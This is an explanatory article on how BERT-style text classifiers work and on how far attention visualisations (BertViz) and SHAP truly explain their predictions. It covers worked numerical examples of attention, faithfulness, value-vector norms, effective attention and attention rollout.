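# Attention Visualisation and SHAP as Explanations of Transformer Text Classifiers

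## How a BERT-style classifier turns a sentence into a label

A text classifier gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Many current classifiers adapt BERT, a neural network that Google researchers trained on general English text and released in 2018. These classifiers return a label and a probability without giving reasons. People who want reasons often use one of two tools. Programs such as BertViz display the network's attention weights, which set how much each position in the text draws on every other position. SHAP, a method and software library, gives each word or phrase a share of the prediction.

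These classifiers are small by the standards of 2026, and people still build them in large part because they are cheap to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT, adapted to a standard dataset of positive and negative movie-review phrases called SST-2, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 large language model given a few examples in its prompt. Both scored 94.4 on macro F1, which counts the two classes equally, but a million requests cost about $8 with BERT and $600 with Claude. The tie probably overstates BERT's relative accuracy. The training and test splits together make up SST-2's original training set, where many phrases are fragments of the same sentence, so the test phrases may overlap with those BERT was trained on. On full-length IMDB reviews, the prompted models beat the best BERT-style model by one to two points. The price difference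 held on every dataset.

Price and speed matter most where a check runs on every message. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates detectors of prompt injection, which is text that slips instructions into an AI system's input. Its sample, which began with the most downloaded detectors on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, includes many descendants of BERT. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, built a moderation filter with 145 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that handles a request in 0.019 seconds, while a moderator with 7 billion parameters takes 0.744 seconds. Larger models still do better on multilingual text and on chatbot replies. Outside AI safety, Wikipedia's developers are rolling out Tone Check, which uses a BERT model to catch biased wording in edits, according to their task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. Such filters need explanations because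 reviewers and auditors may have to check a blocked prompt against company policy or the law, as Islam and Surdeanu (2026) point out in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*.

### One sentence through the network

*Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, uses a small public sentiment classifier and includes the test sentence "I like this movie." The classifier is a version of DistilBERT. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a network with half as many layers as BERT to reproduce BERT's outputs. BERT-base, the usual size, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and 110 million parameters. DistilBERT has six such layers and 66 million parameters, and otherwise works almost the same way.

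The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. "I like this movie." becomes five tokens, counting the full stop. A rarer word can take several tokens, and "underfunded" takes three. The software then adds a special token, [CLS], at the start of the text and another, [SEP], at the end, so the network receives seven tokens for "I like this movie."

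The software looks up each token in a table to get its vector, a list of 768 numbers. It then adds a second vector for the token's position, so "like" in third place starts with a different vector from "like" in tenth place. BERT also adds a third vector to mark which of two texts the token belongs to; DistilBERT does not. At this stage, the vector at "movie" contains no information about the rest of the sentence.

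Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, 12 heads work in parallel. Each head computes a value vector from every position. Then, for each position, it adds up the value vectors of all seven positions, each multiplied by an attention weight between 0 and 1. The seven weights used for one position sum to 1. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes the weights as governing how "important" each token is for the next vector at the current position. "Important" here refers only to a single head's output at a single position. Only the attention part moves information between positions. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, expanding its vector to 3,072 numbers, applying a non-linear function and shrinking the result back to 768.

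Each of a layer's two parts adds its result to the vector it received (a residual connection), and a normalisation step then rescales the sum. After six layers, the final vector at "movie" is therefore its starting vector plus twelve additions, with rescaling in between, and the additions may carry information from anywhere in the sentence. The four-word sentence takes up seven positions, so each head computes 7 × 7 = 49 attention weights. With 12 heads in each of the six layers, the total is 3,528.

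Of the seven vectors that the last layer outputs, the classifier uses only the one at [CLS]. Anything "like" contributes to the label must therefore reach that position through attention, either directly or through other positions. In the last layer, the attention weights from the other six positions cannot affect the label because the classifier does not use the vectors they produce, but a visualisation of that layer still shows those weights.

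A classification layer turns the [CLS] vector into one score per label. In the original design, described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), this layer is a table with one row of weights per label, so two labels need 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights.

### From scores to log-odds

The two class scores can be any numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. With two labels, only the gap between the scores matters. If p is the probability of "positive", then

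log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) = score for positive − score for negative.

For "I like this movie.", the log-odds are 5.16 and the probability of "positive" is 0.994. The classifier also labels a complaint in the notebook about silly prosthetics and cheap cardboard sets "positive", with probability 0.924. The odds for that text are 0.924 divided by 0.076, or about 12.2 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 12.2, which is 2.50. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of one half, and the classifier labels a text "negative" when its log-odds are below 0.

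Probabilities are awkward for a method that divides a prediction into shares, because the same change in the scores changes the probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a text's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but would raise the complaint's only from 0.924 to 0.971. For this reason, SHAP's notebook switches to log-odds after a first run on probabilities.

### What fine-tuning changes

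Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT without sentiment labels, on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles. They selected 15% of the tokens, masked most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another, using the vector at [CLS]. They warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

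Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. A developer adds the classification layer, runs labelled texts through the network and adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise the probability of the correct label. The SST-2 dataset supplies about 67,000 examples. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, the documentation page for the classifier in SHAP's notebook, lists three passes over the data in batches of 32, or about 6,300 adjustments. It reports an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 92.7% for BERT-base.

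Standard fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, including those the heads use to compute their attention weights. An attention pattern found in pretrained BERT may therefore be absent from a fine-tuned classifier, or may serve a different function there. Training rewards only the correct label, so the classifier can learn any regularity in the examples that helps to predict it. In the documentation page's example, "This film was filmed in France" gets a probability of 0.89 for "positive", but the probability is 0.08 when "Afghanistan" replaces "France". In log-odds, that is a fall from 2.09 to −2.44, although the sentence expresses no opinion of the film.

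### Three questions about one prediction

A reader of the Afghanistan result may want to know where information moved inside the network, which words the output depends on, or what steps took the network from the text to the label. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Attention weights, which BertViz displays, show how much [CLS] or any other position drew on the position of "Afghanistan" in each head. They are part of the model's computation, so nobody has to estimate them. They do not show how much that information affected the label, because many further calculations separate any one weight from the class scores. For this reason, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, cautions that the patterns in individual heads do not give the full picture.

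SHAP measures how the output depends on the words. It runs the classifier on many versions of the text with some of the words masked, and computes each word's share as an average over the resulting changes in output. Swapping one country for another, which lowered the log-odds by 4.5, is a smaller experiment of the same kind. Because SHAP uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, two classifiers that gave identical outputs on every text would get identical SHAP values under the same settings, however different their heads and layers.

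Neither attention visualisation nor SHAP directly shows the steps between the sentence and the label. Perhaps "Afghanistan" appeared mostly in bad reviews in the training set, and the network scores the name on its own. Or perhaps the network combines the name with "filmed in" into something like "war film" and scores that. Either route could produce the output of 0.08, and either would fit a large SHAP value on "Afghanistan" or a thick line from [CLS] to that word. To tell the routes apart, a researcher would have to guess which internal part combines the words, alter it, and check whether the output changes as expected.

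Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make much the same distinction for larger models. They write that word attributions often measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the given text. Probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors, show that the vectors contain some piece of information but not whether the network uses it. Madsen and colleagues are promoting an alternative, a language model trained from the start to be interpretable, but the distinction holds regardless of that model's merits.

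### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

They illustrate the difference with an invented system that colours the words of a text by their supposed importance. The system colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions that came with sensible-looking words, distrust the ones that came with punctuation, and catch more of the classifier's mistakes than before, so the system would do well in a user study. Yet the coloured words have no connection with anything the classifier computed, so the explanations for the correct predictions are plausible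 but entirely unfaithful.

Real heat maps carry the same risk in a milder form. If a tool shades "like" darkest in "I like this movie.", the result looks right to anyone who reads English, even if the tool ignored the classifier and used a list of positive words. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They list the 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee that introduced SHAP among the works that do not clearly distinguish the two properties.

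Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on what it is meant to explain. An attention weight exactly records one step inside one head, but it may be badly wrong as an explanation of why the text got its label.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be completely faithful, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is, since it might be faithful enough for the sentiment of movie reviews but not for question answering, or for some texts but not others. Faithfulness therefore needs to be tested for a particular tool on a particular model. Islam and Surdeanu write that SHAP may give unfaithful explanations because it is applied after the model is trained, and they train their own prompt filter to mark the important words as it classifies. That may be the better design, but Jacovi and Goldberg hold built-in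 explanations to the same standard as those produced afterwards.

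## Attention weights and the pictures drawn from them

An attention head computes its weights from two short vectors at each position, a query and a key, which it uses only for this purpose. It produces each by multiplying the position's current vector by a separate table of learned numbers, and a third table gives the value vector. In BERT-base, each of these vectors has 64 numbers, because the 12 heads divide the 768 numbers in the position's vector equally between them.

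To find the weight that position i gives position j, the head multiplies the query at i by the key at j, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides this sum, the dot product, by the square root of the vectors' length d, which is 8 in BERT-base. The result is a score, which can be any number. A softmax, the function that also turns class scores into probabilities, then converts all of position i's scores into weights:

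score(i, j) = (query at i · key at j) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, m)), summed over every position m

The sum includes position i itself and the special tokens. When the weight is large, researchers say that position i "attends to" position j.

In a toy example, a head uses vectors of four numbers on a text of three tokens. The query at the first token is (2, 1, 0, 1), and the three keys are (2, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing them by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

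Each weight depends on the whole row of scores. If the third score rose from 0 to 2, the weights would become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first weight would drop from 0.67 even though its query and key had not changed, so a smaller weight need not mean a poorer match. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head cannot attend to nothing. Attention between two words can also differ by direction. The word "movie" may attend strongly to "like" while "like" puts almost no weight on "movie", because one weight uses the query at "movie" and the other uses the query at "like".

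### The three views in BertViz

BertViz draws these weights. Jesse Vig built it on an earlier tool by Llion Jones and describes it in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019). For the two main views, the user runs a text through the model, has the library return the attention weights, and passes them to a display function with the list of tokens. The sample code in its documentation, *BertViz*, loads models without task-specific training. Someone who copies the code without substituting their own fine-tuned classifier will get a normal-looking picture of heads that have not been trained on the task.

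The head view shows one layer. It prints the tokens in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with a stronger line for a larger weight. In the toy example, the first token on the left would have one strong line, one fainter line and one that is hard to see. Each head has its own colour, and the user can switch heads on and off or select a token to see only its row. In the last layer of a classifier, only the row for [CLS] on the left can affect the label, so that is the row to select.

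Vig's example for this view uses GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Vig gave it the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", and GPT-2 continued with a reply to the question, as if "She" were the nurse. When the prompt ended in "He", the continuation was a question to "her" about a heart attack, as if "He" were the doctor. Vig then displayed a head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse" and "He" attends more to "doctor", and suggested that how the model resolves pronouns may encode gender bias.

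The two continuations are some evidence of bias even without the picture. The picture shows where the network may make the link, but Vig did not alter the head to see whether the continuations changed. Vig also claimed less for the method as 2019 went on. An earlier description of the tool, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), presents attention as helpful for interpreting a model's decisions. The later paper adds that attention's value for explaining individual predictions may be limited, and the current documentation refers users to other tools if they want to know how the input influences the output.

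The model view shows every head at once, in a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The grid has 144 thumbnails for BERT-base and 72 for DistilBERT. Each thumbnail shows only the pattern of lines, and clicking on it shows the tokens. Horizontal lines mean that each token attends to itself, and parallel slanting lines mean that each attends to a neighbour. If the lines meet at one point, nearly every token attends to the same one.

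When the input is two sentences, some thumbnails show a cross-hatch of lines running from each sentence to the other. Vig's example is head 0 in layer 3 of BERT. In paraphrase detection, where a classifier decides whether two texts mean the same, such heads are a sensible place to start looking because they might show which words the model matches up. However, Vig demonstrated the tool on pretrained BERT, whose training included judging whether one passage followed another, and heads that connect two texts may have developed for that purpose.

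The neuron view shows how one row of attention weights is calculated. When the user selects a token, the columns show its query, the key at every position, the element-wise products of the query and each key, the dot products and the weights. Positive numbers are blue and negative ones are orange. For the toy head, the product column would contain 4, 0, 0, 0 for the first key and 2, 0, 0, 0 for the second, so the whole pattern comes from the first number in the query.

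Vig used the neuron view on a GPT-2 head whose weights fall off with distance. The queries were almost the same at every position except the first, so the weights hardly depended on the words, and a few of the 64 numbers produced most of the decline. This explains the weights, though not what the head contributes to the output. The view works only with the modified copies of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa that come with BertViz. For a DistilBERT classifier like the one in SHAP's notebook, only the head and model views are available.

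### What the heads usually attend to

To find out what heads do in general, rather than on a single sentence, Clark and colleagues ran pretrained BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages. Each passage was at most 128 tokens long and consisted of two consecutive paragraphs, with a [SEP] token after each paragraph.

Many of the patterns they found have little to do with meaning. Four heads gave more than half their attention on average to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Many heads in the early layers concentrated on [CLS], and many in the last layers on full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. Since two of the 128 tokens are [SEP], an even spread would have given them about 1.6%. A version of BERT trained on lower-case text showed a similar pattern, so it is probably not specific to one training run.

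Other heads spread their attention widely. Clark and colleagues measured this by entropy, the sum of −w ln w over the weights w in a row, expressed in nats. The toy row of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 has an entropy of 0.83 nats, the same as an even spread over 2.3 tokens. In BERT's last layer, the attention from [CLS] averaged 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues think this breadth makes sense because pretraining used the [CLS] vector to judge a whole pair of passages. Fine-tuning may change the row, but a user should not expect it to single out one decisive word.

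Some heads follow grammar closely. Clark and colleagues tested each head on newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked how the words depend on each other. For each word, they took the other word that got the most attention as the head's prediction of a grammatically related word. They compared these predictions with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as one place to the right, using the distance that worked best for each grammatical relation.

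| Relation | Best head's accuracy (%) | Fixed-distance rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the" and "film") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

BERT had no training in grammar, so the results for determiners and direct objects are impressive. The scoring was a little generous for possessives, because 's counted as correct although the linguists had marked a different word. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head was hardly better than a rule that always picks the next word. No head captured sentence structure as a whole. The best one scored 34.5% over all relations, eight points more than the same rule.

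The grammatical information is spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the weights of all 144 heads, together with vectors for the words themselves, and it found the right word 77% of the time. They also tested links between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "She" and "nurse". The best head picked a correct earlier expression in 65% of cases. A rule that picks the nearest expression with the same main word was right in 52% of cases, and a slightly more elaborate set of rules was right in 69%.

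### Why [SEP] gets so much attention

Clark and colleagues suggest that [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. A head that links direct objects to verbs has no such link to make at an adverb, but its weights there must still sum to 1. That head puts most of its attention on [SEP] at words that are not nouns. [SEP] probably does not collect a summary of the passage for other positions to use. If it did, the [SEP] positions should attend to the whole passage, but Clark and colleagues found that more than 90% of their attention goes to [SEP] tokens.

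Suppose, for example, that three ordinary words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that [SEP] has a score of 5. Then [SEP] gets 0.93 of the attention, and the words get 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. If the first word's score rises to 8 because it is the verb the head responds to, that word gets 0.95. So [SEP] can act as a default that receives most of the attention unless a word matches well enough. This default has little effect only if the value vector at [SEP] adds little to the result, which the weights cannot show.

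Clark and colleagues tested the idea by computing the gradient of BERT's error in guessing masked words with respect to each attention weight. This gradient measures how fast the error changes when the weight changes slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small, so giving [SEP] slightly more or less attention hardly affects the error.

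This supports the no-op reading but does not prove it. A gradient measures the effect of a small change in one weight while the others stay fixed. But the weights in each row of an attention head sum to 1, so any weight taken from [SEP] has to go to other tokens. Moving 0.5 from [SEP] to a noun could change the output a good deal, even if the gradient for [SEP] itself were zero.

GPT-2 does much the same without a [SEP]. Vig's earlier paper reports that many GPT-2 heads put all their attention on the first token, the only one visible from every position in a left-to-right model. Vig took this to mean that the text lacked whatever the head responds to, and proposed a dedicated null position to absorb the attention, which would at least make the pictures easier to read. Researchers now call a place that absorbs attention in this way an "attention sink". OpenAI's gpt-oss, a much newer language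 model, has attention sinks built in, and according to Hugging Face's page for the model, they need access to the scores before the softmax. That fits the view that the softmax creates the need for sinks, though it doesn't test why BERT came to use [SEP] this way.

A strong line to [SEP] may mean that the head contributed nothing at that position, and it usually does not mean that [SEP] was important to the classifier.

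### Choices that change the picture

Because lines to [SEP] are common and uninformative, people often hide them. Clark and colleagues hide them in a picture of one head "for clarity". This is harmless if the remaining lines keep their strength, but some displays rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. The following invented row gives the attention from [CLS] in one head for "I like this movie."

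| | [CLS] | I | like | this | movie | . | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As computed | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Special tokens removed, rest rescaled | – | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.07 | – |

After rescaling, "like" appears to supply half of what the head passes on. Its actual weight in the calculation is 0.07, half of what it would get if the head spread its attention evenly over the seven positions. Clark and colleagues ignored both special tokens when they looked for grammar, which was reasonable because they wanted to know which word a head prefers. With a classifier, we usually want to know how much the word matters, so the removed weight of 0.86 is essential information.

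Averaging over heads can instead hide a strong link. If one head in a layer gives "like" a weight of 0.84 and the other eleven give it 0.02 each, the average is 0.09. BertViz keeps the heads separate, but many home-made heat maps average them, sometimes without their makers noticing. PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention*, a ready-made attention component, averages the returned weights over heads unless the user turns this off. Hugging Face's library returns each head's weights separately for the BERT of Devlin and colleagues, so anyone who averages them does so deliberately. Averaging over layers as well adds another problem, because by the later layers the vector at "like" also contains information from other words. Methods such as attention rollout try to address this.

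When the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, their weights have to be combined into one. About 8% of the words in the text that Clark and colleagues used to study grammar were split. They added the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, so that the weights from each word still sum to 1. If [CLS] gives the three pieces of "underfunded" weights of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, the word gets 0.30, whereas averaging would give 0.10. Adding is better because it gives the total weight on the word, but it favours words that the tokenizer splits. A head that spread its attention evenly over all tokens would give "underfunded" three times as much weight as "film", which is a single token.

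Differences in text length and numbering can also make comparisons misleading. A weight of 0.10 is less than an even share of attention in a text of seven tokens, but about thirteen times an even share in a text of 128. BertViz numbers layers and heads from 0, so the last head in BERT-base is head 11 of layer 11. A reader who uses the numbers from a paper that counts from 1 will find the wrong head.

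### Getting the weights from current software

Attention weights take up a lot of memory. A text of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT normally accepts, has 512 × 512 weights in each head, or nearly 38 million across all 144 heads. Fast attention routines therefore avoid storing them. One such routine, FlashAttention, computes attention in small blocks and never writes the full table of weights to the graphics processor's main memory. Raschka explains that it still computes standard attention, with only small rounding differences in the results.

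A classifier may therefore work normally but have no attention weights to show. In PyTorch's attention component, users have to turn off the return of weights to get the fast routine. Hugging Face's guide *Attention backends* lists that fast routine, SDPA, as the default in the Transformers library. Users can instead choose "eager", the plain version that keeps the full table of attention weights.

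The library's response to a request for weights from a fast routine has varied. When Hugging Face added SDPA to BERT in 2024, the documentation in its *Add support for sdpa* explained that SDPA could not return the weights, and that the library would print a warning and fall back to eager. Code for other models has rejected the request, as a user of the speech recogniser Whisper describes in a forum post, *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*. The current guide does not specify which behaviour to expect, and the sample code for BertViz does not set an attention routine. The safe course is to choose eager explicitly when loading the classifier. The user can then check that the library returns one array per layer, with a table for each head in which every row sums to 1. Apart from rounding, the classifier would use the same weights under the fast routine,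 so the picture remains valid for the model in everyday use.

### One head among 144

If the right model is loaded and the weights are unaltered, a BertViz picture shows exactly how a given head weighted the positions in the input. Problems arise when a user looks through the heads for one that makes sense.

A user who already believes that "like" decided the label will often find a head with a strong line from [CLS] to "like", whether or not that line had any effect. A colleague who suspects "movie" may well find a head for that too. BERT-base has 144 heads. If a text had 20 tokens and each head gave its largest weight from [CLS] to a random token, about seven heads on average would give it to any given token, and the chance that none did would be less than one in a thousand. Real attention is not random, and the heads' tendency to attend to [SEP] makes such matches less common than this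 calculation suggests.

Clark and colleagues also searched all 144 heads for the best one, but their results are much harder to attribute to luck. They chose the relation beforehand, counted over a large body of text, and compared the head with a simple rule. The head beat the rule by 47 points on direct objects, which is too large a margin to come from trying 144 heads. BertViz users can apply the same method by choosing a head on some texts, writing down what it is supposed to do, and counting how often it does so on texts they have not yet looked at. Vig gives no such count for the head that links "She" to "nurse". Even a good count would show only where the head attends, not what it contributes to the model. Clark and colleagues did not switch off their direct-object head to see what BERT would lose without it.

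## From attention weight to contribution inside the network

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. A token's contribution therefore depends on both its value vector and its weight, but an attention visualisation shows only the weight.

In an invented example, a head in the last layer of a sentiment classifier computes its output at [CLS]. The third column shows how much each token's value vector would change the score for "positive" if its attention weight were 1.

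| Token | Attention weight | Effect on "positive" per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| film | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| awful | 0.10 | −3.0 | −0.30 |

"Awful" has the smallest attention weight but by far the largest contribution, which lowers the score for "positive". BertViz's head view would show a strong line to [SEP] and a faint one to "awful". Together the three tokens lower the score by 0.19. The contributions of the other two alone would raise it by 0.11.

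Such sums are exact only if the class score is a linear function of the head's output. In BERT, normalisation and a feed-forward network come between the two, so any real figures for the third column would be estimates.

### The length of the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured part of what the weights leave out. A head in BERT-base produces 64 numbers, and a further table of learned numbers converts them into the 768 that the layer adds to the position's vector. Because this conversion is linear, it makes no difference whether it comes before or after the weighted sum:

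head's addition at position i = Σ weight(i, j) × f(j), summed over every position j

Here f(j) is the converted value vector from position j. Kobayashi and colleagues measured j's contribution as the length of weight(i, j) × f(j). They called the method norm-based analysis, since "norm" is the mathematical term for a vector's length.

They ran pretrained BERT-base on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. In one second-layer head, the longest converted vector was 13 times as long as the shortest, so two tokens with equal attention weights could contribute very different amounts. The lengths varied much less in most heads. On average, their standard deviation was 22% of their mean.

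The lengths also help test the idea that attending to [SEP] is a way for a head to do nothing, which can only be true if [SEP] adds little. The rank correlation between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its converted vector was −0.69, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Large weights on [SEP] thus tend to go with short vectors, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that the product of weight and length was generally small. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Vector length rose with the rarity of the word (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the weights hardly varied with frequency.

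However, a vector's length does not indicate its direction. The vectors for "great" and "awful" could be equally long but push the score in opposite directions, and a long vector could have no effect on the score. Two long vectors can also cancel each other out.

### Neither a sign nor a class

An attention weight cannot be negative, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against a label. It is also not specific to any label. In a classifier that sorts news into four topics, the same weights are used to compute all four scores, although one word may raise the score for "sport" and lower the one for "business".

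Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a classifier simple enough for exact formulas. It has one attention layer, and its heads pass their outputs at [CLS] straight to a linear classification layer. There are no residual connections or feed-forward parts. The score is the average over heads of

Σ weight(t) × (w · v(t)), summed over every token t

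where v(t) is the token's value vector and w holds the classification layer's weights for that head. This is the calculation in the table above, with w · v(t) as the third column.

Lopardo and colleagues then derived the explanations that other methods would produce for this classifier. The gradient of the score with respect to a token's input vector has two parts, one from the change in the token's value vector and the other from the change in its key, which moves attention towards or away from the token. Both parts are proportional to the attention weight, which helps explain why gradients and attention can correlate. But both also depend on the classification layer, so they can be negative when the attention weight is positive.

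The other main result concerns LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores. For long texts without repeated words, LIME gives each word approximately

1.5 × (the word's contribution − the contribution of an "unknown word" token in its place).

If the unknown-word token contributed nothing, a word with a contribution of −0.30 would get −0.45. A word whose value vector had no effect on the score would get about 0, however much attention it received.

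In one sentiment example, only attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, whether the weights were averaged over heads or the largest was taken. All the methods ranked "questionable" highly, but only LIME and one of the gradient methods showed negative contributions.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and perturbation methods can reveal more than attention weights alone. Their formulas hold only for one layer, and they warn that approximation errors may build up in deeper networks. Still, a single layer is the most favourable case for attention weights, because nothing bypasses attention and no earlier layer has mixed the words.

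### What bypasses attention and what mixes the words

In BERT, a residual connection carries each position's vector past the attention sublayer. If the position of "awful" puts all its attention on [SEP], its vector still carries information about "awful" into the next layer. Information that reached [CLS] in layer 4 can also stay there without [CLS] attending to its source again. "Awful" could therefore decide the label even if [CLS] gave it almost no attention in the last layer.

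The feed-forward part has no attention weights to display, although in BERT-base it has about twice as many parameters as the attention part. Suppose attention has brought information about "not" and "good" to one position. The feed-forward part might combine the two into a sign of a bad review, or it might respond to "good" alone. That layer's attention picture would be the same in both cases.

In higher layers, the vector at each position depends less on that position's own input token. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in pretrained BERT-base on 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, with 58 tokens on average. For each position, they computed how strongly the vector responded to small changes in each input token, as a share of its total response to all tokens. The median share for a position's own token fell from 30.6% after layer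 1 to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, 30% of positions responded more to some other token than to their own.

An even split among 58 tokens would give each 1.7%, so a position's own token still contributes more than most. It also remains identifiable. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear function to turn final-layer vectors back into input vectors, then picked the closest match in the same text, which identified 93% of the tokens. A vector can apparently remain identifiable as its original word while taking most of its content from other words. This does little to help a reader interpret a line from [CLS] to "film" in the last layer, because what [CLS] takes from that position may have come from "awful".

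### Different weights with the same result

Brunner and colleagues also proved that in long texts, different attention weights can produce the same output from a head. For example, suppose three tokens have the single-number value vectors 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token's weight falls by two thirds, but nothing later in the network changes.

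If a text has more tokens than a value vector has numbers, some value vectors must be combinations of others, so certain changes to the weights cancel out. The changed weights must still sum to 1, which removes one degree of freedom, and none may be negative. Softmax makes every weight positive, so small enough changes cannot make any negative. BERT-base has value vectors of 64 numbers, so such changes exist for every text of 66 tokens or more. A text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent ways to change each row of weights without affecting the head's output. The proof does not apply to "I like this movie.", which has only seven tokens.

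The picture of a long text is still not arbitrary, because the queries and keys determine one set of weights for a given text, and the alternatives may be weights that the head could never produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) notes that the analysis covers only the step where the head combines value vectors, and argues that the size of the key vectors matters too. It proposes smaller keys, or value vectors as long as the position's full vector, but either change requires building a different classifier. For an existing classifier, the proof means that some of the visible differences between weights may have no effect.

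Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the rest "effective attention". In the small case, both sets of weights reduce to 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which still give an output of 2. On the Wikipedia passages, effective attention was the same as ordinary attention in texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two differed more as texts became longer. Effective attention did not show the peak at [SEP] in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues later found by measuring vector lengths.

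Effective attention weights need not sum to 1, and some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant, "efficient" attention, whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Both versions concern the output of a single head, so neither shows whether the attention that remains affects the label.

### Following attention back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to deal with the mixing by tracing attention through all the layers below. Their simpler method, attention rollout, averages each layer's weights over its heads to get a table W. It then mixes W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, in which each position attends only to itself, to represent the residual connection:

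A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

rollout = A(last layer) × … × A(layer 2) × A(layer 1)

Matrix multiplication multiplies the weights along each path from a position down to an input token, then adds up the products. The following invented network has two layers and three tokens, and only the [CLS] row matters in layer 2.

| | [CLS] | film | awful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from [CLS] | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
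| Layer 1, from "film" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 1, from "awful" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, from [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rollout for [CLS] | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Flow for [CLS] | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In layer 2, [CLS] attends three times as much to "film" as to "awful". But the position of "film" already drew heavily on "awful" in layer 1, so rollout gives the two words almost equal weight. Including residual connections, "awful" gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 through [CLS], 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 through "film", and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 through its own position, for a total of 0.23.

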